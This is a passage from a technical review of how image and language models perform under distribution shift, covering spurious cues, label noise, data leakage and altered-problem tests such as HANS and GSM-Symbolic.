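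Salaudeen and colleagues also ran image-text models zero-shot on the selected examples. The models that did better on ordinary data also did better on the selected data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This is evidence that wrong labels don't fully explain the reversals, since better image-text models should also score worse on mislabelled examples, at least if they are accurate enough to predict the correct labels. The result is consistent with the reversals coming from cues that models learn from one particular training set. The researchers warn against taking it as proof of robustness, because the image-text models had no special training on either the ordinary or the shifted data, and their pretraining may have included both.

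It is only partly clear what the selected examples have in common. The selected wildlife pictures include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the pictures left out tend to show a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. Of the selected X-rays, 68% had a label for less common conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% of all the shifted X-rays. The team used AI models to describe the other picture sets, but the descriptions were too inconsistent to rely on.

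The team trained only older generations of models. The image models range from AlexNet to the vision transformers of the early 2020s, and the language models from BERT to the smallest GPT-2. For these models, the evidence supports the wording in the conference abstract, that accuracy on the line "can be an artifact" of mixing different kinds of examples. The wording in a preprint of the same paper is "is often", which is harder to justify from seven shifts and a search designed to find exceptions.

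### Tests without a harmful shift

Ordinary training often gives the highest accuracy under distribution shift on tests that researchers use to compare methods for avoiding spurious correlations. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the tests. Suppose a cow detector that relies on grass is tested on photographs from another country, where cows also stand in pastures. Grass helps on both the original and the new photographs, so models that detect grass better score higher on both, and the two accuracies fall on a line when plotted against each other. This test would not measure how well the models recognize cows on beaches.

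Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions that a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on a spurious cue, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Accuracy on the line does appear in most leading tests, so the researchers conclude that these tests are unsuitable for judging whether a model avoids spurious cues.

This weakens one reading of the many straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. The lines show that gains in ordinary accuracy carry over to those particular shifts, but a model could make such gains while still taking shortcuts. A line does not prove that a test is faulty either, because even a test full of cows on beaches could produce one if none of the models used the background.

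Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the view that a correlation is not spurious if it holds on average in new data, but they argue that it can still harm people in a subgroup where it fails. A hospital can use the average to estimate how many mistakes to expect next month, but the average may not show how well the model works for a patient with an unusual condition.

For future tests, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for events, such as a pandemic, that changed the relation between cues and labels in real data. This would avoid selecting examples based on what models get wrong, a practice that makes ImageNet-A and the OODSelect subsets hard to interpret.

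### When wrong labels reverse the line

Sometimes a reversal appears across a whole test, without any search for it. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Damien Teney and colleagues (2023) used a more diverse selection of models than earlier studies had and found patterns other than the usual positive one on some of their datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, summarize the result as a positive relation on most datasets but not all, and identify one cause of the exceptions.

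In their first experiment, the researchers trained networks to decide whether a pictured handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the answer, and gave some of the training pictures wrong labels. They trained each network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy had higher shifted accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower shifted accuracy when many were wrong.

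More than 400 networks trained on satellite images behaved in the same way. The researchers linked the label to the region of the world and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Networks that memorized the noisy labels showed the reversal. It did not appear when the labels were clean, or when the researchers prevented the networks from memorizing every label, for example by stopping training early. In these experiments, the reversal required both a spurious cue and wrong labels.

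The explanation is that the true features of a picture cannot account for a wrong label. To reproduce the label, a network has to use some irrelevant feature of that picture, and a shift in the irrelevant features then causes errors. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a classifier that adds up weighted features and chooses between two classes by whether the total is positive. Suppose the classifier uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size, and the shift changes only irrelevant features. For an example that the classifier correctly gives a positive total, the chance that the shift overturns the answer is at least

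1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k × (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here γ measures how strongly the shift pushes against the weights, σ is how much the shift varies, and C is the largest total that any example receives. The result requires C to be at most τγk. Under that condition, Γ grows with k, so a classifier that uses more irrelevant features is more likely to fail.

In a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 irrelevant ones and wrong labels on 20% of the examples, adding training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data. Shifted accuracy fell because the classifier used more irrelevant features to fit the growing number of wrong labels. With correct labels, more data raised both accuracies.

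This result supports the critics' view that adding similar data can leave a problem in place, and shows that it can also do harm. But the 50% corruption rate is very high, and the reversal depends on the model memorizing the errors. Web captions contain many mistakes, but the study did not test whether large image-text models memorize enough of them for this to matter.

### Spurious cues in broadly trained models

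CLIP does much better than ImageNet networks on most natural shifts. But *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that this comparison favours CLIP because researchers built the usual tests around the spurious cues that ImageNet-trained models use. The paper's own test, CounterAnimal, tests for the cues that CLIP uses. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animals, with one group showing the animals in their usual habitat and the other showing them against an unusual background, such as a polar bear on grass.

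Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models with different networks and different training data all lost accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet models were little affected. Scaling up the models and improving the training data both helped against these spurious cues.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on the background cannot be the only cause of the drops, because the pictures with unusual backgrounds may differ in other ways that make them harder for CLIP. The comparison with ImageNet models has another weakness, the reverse of the one in ImageNet-A. Because the test was designed to expose CLIP's weak points, it tends to make models with different weak points look better.

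*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the widest study of model size and spurious cues. It evaluates 194 public image-text models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, zero-shot on ImageNet and on two tests of spurious cues. In CelebA, a model decides whether a celebrity has blonde hair, and the cue is gender, because few of the blonde people are men. In UrbanCars, a model decides whether a car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The background and the object are both cues, and both can suggest the wrong answer, as when a pickup appears on a city street beside a traffic light.

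For the two cue tests, the researchers recorded each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst. The table shows how closely the models' ranking by size, or by amount of training data, matches their ranking by performance. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
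| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

With a different set of category sentences, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars results was 0.19 instead of 0.05. That is still weak, but with 194 models the true correlation is probably not zero.

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in network size. The larger network was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it was worse by 4.2 points on average, but this figure combines very large changes in both directions. Google's SigLIP 2, for example, scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4% at three increasing sizes. UrbanCars scores rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the results suggest that a larger network does not reliably help, but they are poor evidence that it does harm.

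Some of these swings may have little to do with backgrounds. When there are only two possible answers, a model that leans towards "country" for every picture will do very badly on some group of city cars, whatever the background. Worst-group accuracy does not distinguish this bias from a real dependence on the cues.

Splitting the UrbanCars pictures by whether the background and object matched the car partly answers this. The relation between network size and accuracy was 0.52 when both matched and 0.16 when both conflicted. For the amount of training data, it was 0.53 with matching cues and 0.54 with conflicting ones. Larger networks thus gained mainly where the context helped, while models trained on more data gained about equally in both cases. Neither relation reversed in the way OODSelect reports for narrowly trained networks.

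The study attributes a gain of up to 25 points to careful selection of training data, but this is less certain. The figure comes from comparing models trained on one filtered collection, which averaged 78.7%, with models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, which averaged 54.1%, and the two groups also differ in model design. In the DataComp collections, where the filtered and unfiltered data come from the same pool, models trained on either kind averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars at a scale of about a billion samples.

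Chatbots that can answer questions about a picture are more complex than image-text models that only match pictures with captions. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test for these chatbots from 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to spurious cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 of those cases. In one example, a model is shown a person with an umbrella and answers that it is raining, although the sun is visible.

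For each of the 194 questions, the team generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept a question only if at least one of three models was 30 points more accurate without the cue, which left 124 questions. The table gives accuracy on the original pictures for those questions, on the generated pictures with the cue, and on ordinary questions from the same sources.

| Model | Original pictures with cue | Generated pictures with cue | Ordinary questions |
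|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model scored below random guessing on the original pictures. For GPT-4o, this is largely because of how the team chose the questions, and other models may share many of its errors. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test, but o3's accuracy on them was still 35 points lower than on ordinary questions.

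The pairs of different sizes do not settle whether scale helps. On the original pictures, the larger Llama got only 8 fewer of the 124 questions right than the smaller one, and the larger Qwen got 5 more. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to 2026 systems.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the cues and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. The model had therefore learned something about ignoring misleading context that carried over to cues it had not been trained on, which is hard to explain as coverage of those particular cues. Its overall performance fell by about 14%, probably because the same kinds of cue are often useful in ordinary pictures. Merely warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%, roughly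 the level of guessing.

### Small distortions with large effects

An average over many kinds of shift can hide failures, as can an average over pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on two sets of questions with pictures, which were altered using 133 synthetic shifts.

On MMBench, the set that depends more on the pictures, most mild alterations lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one point, but a few lowered it far more. Strongly darkening the picture lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur like the view through frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. The largest drop was 34 points, and the alterations that resampled or bent the picture were the most harmful. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because the models process a picture in small square patches, and such changes disturb the patterns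 within each patch.

Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, and mirroring it left to right lowered it by 6.9. These drops are partly due to the test, because the questions and stored answers stayed the same. A model that correctly reports what is on the left of a mirrored picture can be marked wrong.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness does not depend on the number of parameters, but their results are more mixed. They also calculated each model's errors on the altered pictures as a percentage of the errors made by a reference model, Gemma 3. This measure does not adjust for how well each model answers the questions in general.

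| Qwen3-VL model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Errors compared with Gemma 3 | Largest drop from one alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 88.4% | 77.5% | 26.3 points |
| 8 billion parameters | 90.2% | 70.8% | 30.2 points |
| 30 billion parameters | 90.7% | 62.9% | 29.4 points |

Within the Qwen family, larger models made fewer errors on average, although the largest uses only 3 billion of its parameters for any one input. Their worst drop, however, did not shrink. In the InternVL family, the middle of three sizes made the fewest errors. A user who expects a mixture of mild distortions would gain from the larger Qwen model, but one whose software enlarges every picture badly before the model receives it might gain very little.

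## Language models on new kinds of text

A language model trained to answer questions about encyclopedia articles may later have to answer questions about newspaper stories or customer reviews. Around 2020, researchers usually taught a model such a task by fine-tuning it on one labelled dataset. They therefore knew which text was like the fine-tuning data and which was new, and could measure the gap in performance between the two much as others had done for photographs.

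### From Wikipedia to product reviews

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, was released in 2016 and consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a stretch of words in the passage. The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with a correct one.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD by repeating its original procedure with passages from other Wikipedia articles, the New York Times, Reddit, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowd workers wrote the questions under nearly the same instructions as for the original. The team then tested more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard.

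Scores on the new Wikipedia passages differed from the old ones by only 1.5 points on average, so rebuilding the test alone made little difference. Models lost an average of 3.8 points on the Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. On each of these sets, the new scores rose roughly linearly with the SQuAD scores, with slopes of 1.02 for the Times, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon. The scores fit these lines less closely than in ImageNetV2, with an R² of 0.89 for Amazon, or 0.94 on the probit scale.

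The table shows some of the Amazon results. The error ratio, calculated from the scores, treats the distance from 100 as the error.

| | SQuAD | Amazon reviews | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, an older network | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 points | 1.9 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 points | 2.6 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 points | 2.8 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 points | 1.6 |

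As models improve, the gap shrinks and the error ratio grows, as with CIFAR-10. But the models look less robust when compared with people. XLNet-123 almost matched people on SQuAD, yet lost three times as many points as they did on the reviews. The people were the researchers themselves, who had practised on 500 training examples, so they are a demanding baseline. Still, their small loss shows that the reviews were not simply much harder to understand.

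Miller and colleagues could not find what made the reviews harder for models. They sorted the questions by answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required, but none of these explained more than a small part of the drop. Training on more sources helped some models. In a contest where models trained on six question-answering datasets, the best entry beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon, and lay well above the line. Many other entries showed little or no such gain.

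### Older networks and pretrained transformers

BERT and XLNet are transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They learn first from a large body of unlabelled text, for example by filling in missing words, and then from examples of a specific task. Older networks started with little more than a list of numbers representing each word and learned the rest from the task's examples.

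*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared thirteen models of both kinds on seven datasets. In one test, models learned to judge whether film reviews were favourable by training on full-length IMDb reviews by ordinary viewers, and were then tested on short reviews by experts.

| Model | Viewers' reviews | Experts' reviews | Gap |
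|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older network that reads word by word | 89.9% | 63.7% | 26 points |
| ConvNet, an older network that reads short phrases | 91.0% | 83.0% | 8 points |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% | 4 points |
| BERT Large | 92.9% | 88.6% | 4 points |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% | 3 points |

The ConvNet and BERT Base were less than a point apart on ordinary reviews and 4.6 points apart on the experts' reviews, so higher accuracy on ordinary reviews is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Pretraining's advantage was larger in a test of whether two sentences mean similar things. When the sentences changed from image captions to video captions, the LSTM's correlation with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, fell from 76 to 38, while RoBERTa's stayed at 94. But even with pretraining, RoBERTa's correlation fell from 91 to 76 when the sentences changed from headlines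 to other news text.

Larger transformers did not have smaller gaps. BERT Large lost as much as BERT Base on the film reviews and more on the news text, 25 points compared with 17. RoBERTa, which differed from BERT Large mainly in being trained on more text, usually did better. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that diverse pretraining data could improve robustness but that model size did not seem to. But RoBERTa's training text was both larger and more varied, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of quantity and variety. Quantity is not a complete explanation. The GloVe word vectors came from about 840 billion words and word pieces, and BERT learned from only about 3 billion, yet the older networks that used GloVe were less robust than BERT.

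Part of a measured gap can also come from the new test being harder for all models. In a reading test built from news articles, a BERT Base trained on CNN articles scored 53.2% on CNN articles and 46.7% on Daily Mail articles, a drop of 6.5 points. A BERT Base trained on the Daily Mail scored only 48.2% on Daily Mail articles. About 1.5 points of the drop therefore came from training on CNN instead of the Daily Mail, and the other 5 came from the difficulty of the test. Separating the two effects requires a second model trained on the new source, which few robustness studies include.

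Transformers may be less robust than older models, rather than more, when some of the data are noisy. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) found this in a comparison of ten models, reported in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*.

### A shortcut that larger models gave up

Average scores on reviews and news do not show which rule a model has learned. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) looked for one shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that only checks whether the words of the second sentence appear in the first will say that it does.

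The shortcut works well on MNLI, a common training set. Among pairs in which the first sentence contained every word of the second, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that supported the shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation that a model could learn as a separate cue. The team therefore used templates to generate a new test, called HANS, in which half the pairs supported the shortcut and half contradicted it. All four models tested, including BERT, did well on MNLI and answered nearly all the supporting pairs correctly. On the contradicting pairs, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing gives 50%. BERT got every contradicting pair wrong when the subject and object had swapped places.

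Models with similar ordinary accuracy can differ widely in how much they rely on the shortcut. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that BERT models with similar MNLI scores ranged from 5% to 55% accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading. This resembles the variation among tumour classifiers at the new hospital, despite their similar results at the old ones.

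In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) varied model size and the number of training passes through the MNLI data. The last two columns give accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | Overlap helps | Overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT Base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
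| BERT Large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT Large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa Base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa Base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa Large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa Large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

After one pass through the same training examples for the task, RoBERTa Large scored 2 points higher than RoBERTa Base on MNLI and 72 points higher on examples where word overlap between the two sentences suggests the wrong answer. This is some of the clearest evidence against the claim that larger models rely on shortcuts as much as smaller ones do, and MNLI scores alone would not have shown it.

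Bandel and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut as the difference between the last two columns, but this difference can shrink even when a model's average score barely improves. For BERT Base, the difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points with longer training, while the average of the two columns rose only from about 50% to 53%. The model had mostly just become more likely to answer "no", whatever the sentences meant. RoBERTa Large doesn't have this problem, because it scored high in both columns.

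*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) attributes the benefit of pretraining to better generalization from rare counterexamples to spurious correlations. It finds that larger models and more pretraining data help most when these counterexamples are scarcest. Bandel and colleagues found that larger models are much better than smaller ones at predicting improbable sentences but only slightly better at predicting probable ones. Both findings are consistent with larger models making more use of unusual training examples. As Marcus would expect, the models in the 2020 study did not extrapolate to patterns that were absent from training.

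The same shortcut persisted in another task. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" share every word but are different questions. On PAWS, a set of pairs like these, the best model that Bandel and colleagues tested scored 56.6%, compared with 92.5% on ordinary pairs. They ran most of these experiments about two years before publication, so the models were no longer large by 2022 standards.

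### Models that never trained on the task

The next generation of language models could attempt a task without fine-tuning. A user could describe the task in the prompt (zero-shot use) or include a few solved examples there (in-context learning), without changing the model's parameters.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches with fine-tuning, using over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the ordinary test, and fifteen other question-answering datasets were the shifted ones. The fine-tuned models all followed the same trend between ordinary and shifted scores, whatever their design. Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size had no strong relation to effective robustness, the part of a shifted score that ordinary accuracy does not predict. Methods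 meant to improve robustness did not help either.

Zero-shot and in-context models were well above the trend, as CLIP had been for images. Fine-tuning gradually removed this advantage. When the team fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, using more examples raised their SQuAD scores but lowered their effective robustness.

However, the best in-context model was only about as good on the shifted datasets as the best fine-tuned one. It counted as "more robust" because it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. Some of that difference may come from answer style. Datasets differ in how much detail an answer should include, and F1 penalizes a correct answer that is longer than the reference. A fine-tuned model learns how much detail SQuAD's answers include and so avoids the penalty on SQuAD, while a prompted model is probably penalized on every dataset. Shi and colleagues' objection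 about CLIP and ImageNet applies here too, since SQuAD is the ordinary test only for models that trained on it.

The advantage also varied by dataset. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, prompted models were no more robust than fine-tuned ones, except for two large models, GPT-J and OPT-175B.

### Harder shifts and irregular lines

By 2023, some of the shifts commonly used to test language models looked too easy. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted that a model trained on Amazon reviews scored 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, higher than its 90.9% on Amazon. They built a benchmark, BOSS, with five tasks, each with one dataset for training and three for testing under shift. They preferred test sets whose text differed most from the training set and on which a fine-tuned model's performance dropped most.

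They then fine-tuned models of different sizes, with different amounts of data and training, and plotted performance on shifted data against performance on ordinary data, but found no single pattern.

For sentiment, finding names in text and most toxic-comment tests, the points lay near a line with a slope below 1, so the gap widened as models improved. This is the opposite of the SQuAD results and supports the brittleness prediction even when the gap is measured in percentage points. Part of the widening is trivial, because the plots include barely trained models that have almost no gap only because they do so poorly on both tests.

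In question answering, performance on shifted data rose slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and the task itself later, which is consistent with the effect of longer training on HANS. In natural language inference, accuracy on shifted data fell before it rose. In the example they show, however, it stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the accuracy of guessing among three answers, so the fall and rise may mean little.

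In one test, models that were better at detecting toxic comments did worse on comments that a program had altered to fool such models. The researchers suspect that the better models relied more on cues that the alterations removed.

BOSS also included early chatbots. The table compares fine-tuned models with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose prompt contained no examples of the task.

| Test | Role for the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
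|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Ordinary | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| Tweets | Shifted | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| Experts' film reviews | Shifted | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| SQuAD | Ordinary | 93.1 | 81.2 |
| Questions on CNN articles | Shifted | 63.8 | 47.7 |
| Quiz-show questions | Shifted | 37.5 | 64.4 |
| Names in Wikipedia | Ordinary | 79.9 | 36.5 |
| Names in legal text | Shifted | 48.0 | 30.3 |

The fine-tuned models did better on the ordinary tests. Yuan and colleagues recommend large language models for shifted data, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was ahead on only 8 of the 15 shifted sets, and on none of the sets that tested finding names. The choice of test sets also favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the team had picked sets on which its own fine-tuned models did badly. A model with different weaknesses was likely to compare well on those sets, as CLIP did on ImageNet-A.

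The same caution applies to a hint that larger models are more robust. On the nine shifted test sets for sentiment, inference and question answering, a fine-tuned T5 model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 3.2 points higher than the smaller T5 in the table. On the three ordinary sets, it scored only 0.7 points higher. But the smaller model's failures had guided the choice of tests.

These scores are out of date because OpenAI and its competitors have replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo several times. For many tasks, people now write instructions to a general model instead of fine-tuning a classifier. This change raised accuracy, but it also removed the fine-tuning step that the measurements depended on.

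### No ordinary test for current models

Computing effective robustness requires a test from the same source as the model's training data, a test from a different source, and a set of comparison models to fit the line relating scores on the two tests. Outsiders cannot be sure they have any of these for the leading commercial models, because the developers keep their training data private and it may include much of the public web.

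Yuan and colleagues cautioned about their own results that it was unclear which datasets were really OOD for large language models. The only shift they considered confirmed was in time, for text published after a model's training data had been collected. Zhang, Wu and colleagues' survey, *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), describes pretraining data as covering "vast scenarios", so that general robustness tests face the problem of leaked test data. Some studies assume that their test sets are OOD. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this as an assumption for its two test sets and the models it evaluates.

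Leaked test data can raise or lower a model's measured effective robustness without changing its ability on new questions. Suppose a model would score 80% on an ordinary test and 70% on a shifted one, exactly as the line predicts. If the shifted questions were in its training data and it scores 78% on them, its effective robustness appears to be +8 points. If the ordinary questions leaked instead and it scores 90% on those, the line might predict 82% on the shifted test. The model still scores 70% there, so its effective robustness appears to be −12 points.

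Choosing a reference test by convention does not help much. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 17 points lower on tweets than on Amazon reviews, but it may have learned from both, and the tweets may be harder. For BERT, a second model trained on the Daily Mail settled whether one of the two news sources was harder, but nobody outside OpenAI could train a GPT-3.5 without tweets. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the solved Amazon examples in the prompt with ones from the tweet dataset, the score rose only from 65.3 to 66.8. That could mean that the model was already well trained on tweets, or that a few examples were not enough to teach it anything.

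Testing a model on text written after its training date ensures that it has not trained on copies of the test. But a new film review may closely resemble thousands of old ones, so newer text may differ very little in content from the training data. The test also stops being new once later models train on it. Researchers have therefore turned to altering known problems and measuring how far accuracy falls from the original version to the altered one. This method does not require a test drawn from the same source as the training data.

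### Recent work with known training data

The older method still works for systems that researchers train themselves. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) studied search engines that use a network to turn the query and each document into a list of numbers, then rank documents by how well their lists match the query's. They fine-tuned BERT models with 0.5 to 82 million parameters on MS MARCO, a set of English web searches, and tested them on other MS MARCO searches and on BEIR, a collection of 18 retrieval datasets from other fields. They did the same in Chinese with ERNIE models.

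For each query, a model had to pick out the right passage from 256 random ones, and its loss was lower the more probability it gave to the right one. With N for the number of parameters, the results fitted the formula

loss = (M / N)^μ + δ

where M, μ and δ are constants fitted separately for ordinary and OOD data, and δ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. A formula of the same form described the effect of training on 30,000 to 480,000 examples.

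Both kinds of loss fell as models grew, but OOD loss fell more slowly than ordinary loss, so the gap between familiar and new fields tended to widen. More training data tended to narrow the gap because it helped more on OOD data than on ordinary data. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset offers more varied examples. They also suggest that added parameters may bring more vulnerable neurons, but the scaling results give no direct evidence of this.

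The benefit of data is surprising because, in the image experiments, more pictures from the same source moved models along the line but not above it. The two results may be compatible. Liu and colleagues use "robustness" for performance on the new data, without subtracting what ordinary performance predicts, and a steep line would also produce larger gains on the new data. Their losses also come from different test collections, so a one-point difference in loss on one may not be equivalent to a one-point difference on the other.

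The formulas describe the experiments better than they support practical claims. According to the paper, improving a 7-billion-parameter retrieval model by 10% on both kinds of data would take ten times the data and about 175 billion parameters, which is about two thousand times as many as the models behind the formula have. The fine-tuning data are known, but BERT had already learned from general text, so the 18 datasets may not have been wholly new to it.

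Even when the training set is known, a shifted test can fail to reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared out-of-distribution scores in question answering with direct evidence that models used particular shortcuts. The datasets differed greatly in how well they revealed this reliance, and some were worse guides than an ordinary in-distribution test. One reason is that the training set and the new test can share a shortcut, as photographs from two countries do when both show cows in pastures. HANS exposed the word-overlap shortcut because its makers suspected that models used it and wrote sentences in which it fails.

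## Language models on altered and unfamiliar problems

Tests on altered problems give a model the same problem in a familiar form and an altered one. Replacing Anna's 12 apples with Omar's 17 pears should not affect the model's accuracy if it has a general method, but should lower it if the model relies on having seen the problem before.

### Scoring the pairs

Suppose two models attempt the original and altered versions of 100 problems. Model A solves 60 of the originals and 55 of the altered versions, while Model B solves 95 and 88. Model A solves both versions of 44 problems, and Model B solves both versions of 87.

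| Measure | Model A | Model B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation drop | 5 points | 7 points | A |
| Error ratio | 1.1 | 2.4 | A |
| Drop relative to original accuracy | 8.3% | 7.4% | B |
| Share of solved problems still solved | 73% | 92% | B |

The perturbation drop is small for A because gains offset most of the losses. A fails on the altered versions of 16 problems it had solved, but it solves the altered versions of 11 it had got wrong. The share of originally solved problems that A still solves after alteration counts only the losses. However, this share would fall even without alterations if a model's answers varied from one attempt to the next, because the model would fail some problems it had solved before.

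None of the four measures can tell whether the altered problem is simply harder. That depends on how the testers made the change.

### New numbers, new names and irrelevant clauses

GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths questions that became a standard test after 2021. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They also made versions with two extra clauses that complicate the calculation, and versions with a clause irrelevant to the answer. The table shows percentage accuracy for six of the 25 models they tested.

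| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two further clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

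Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as support for the hypothesis that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The drops from changing names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point and o1-mini gained. Other models lost more, but all were tested on variants of the same 100 problems, so if the originals happened to use easy numbers, that alone would make every model do worse on the variants.

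Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that this had partly happened. They re-ran 20 of the open models and fitted, for each one,

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × altered + u

where "altered" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and u is a separate allowance for how hard each of the 100 templates is. A negative β₁ means that the alteration itself does harm. It was statistically distinguishable from zero for only 8 of the 20 models, and that is without correcting for having tested so many.

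They then measured how large the numbers in each question were by adding up their logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A question that mentions 6, 40 and 300 has a γ of about 4.9. The variants had larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that the range did not grow significantly. With γ added to the formula, the effect of alteration was no longer significant for four of the remaining eight models. One small model, Phi-2, no longer showed a significant effect once it could write a short program to do the arithmetic.

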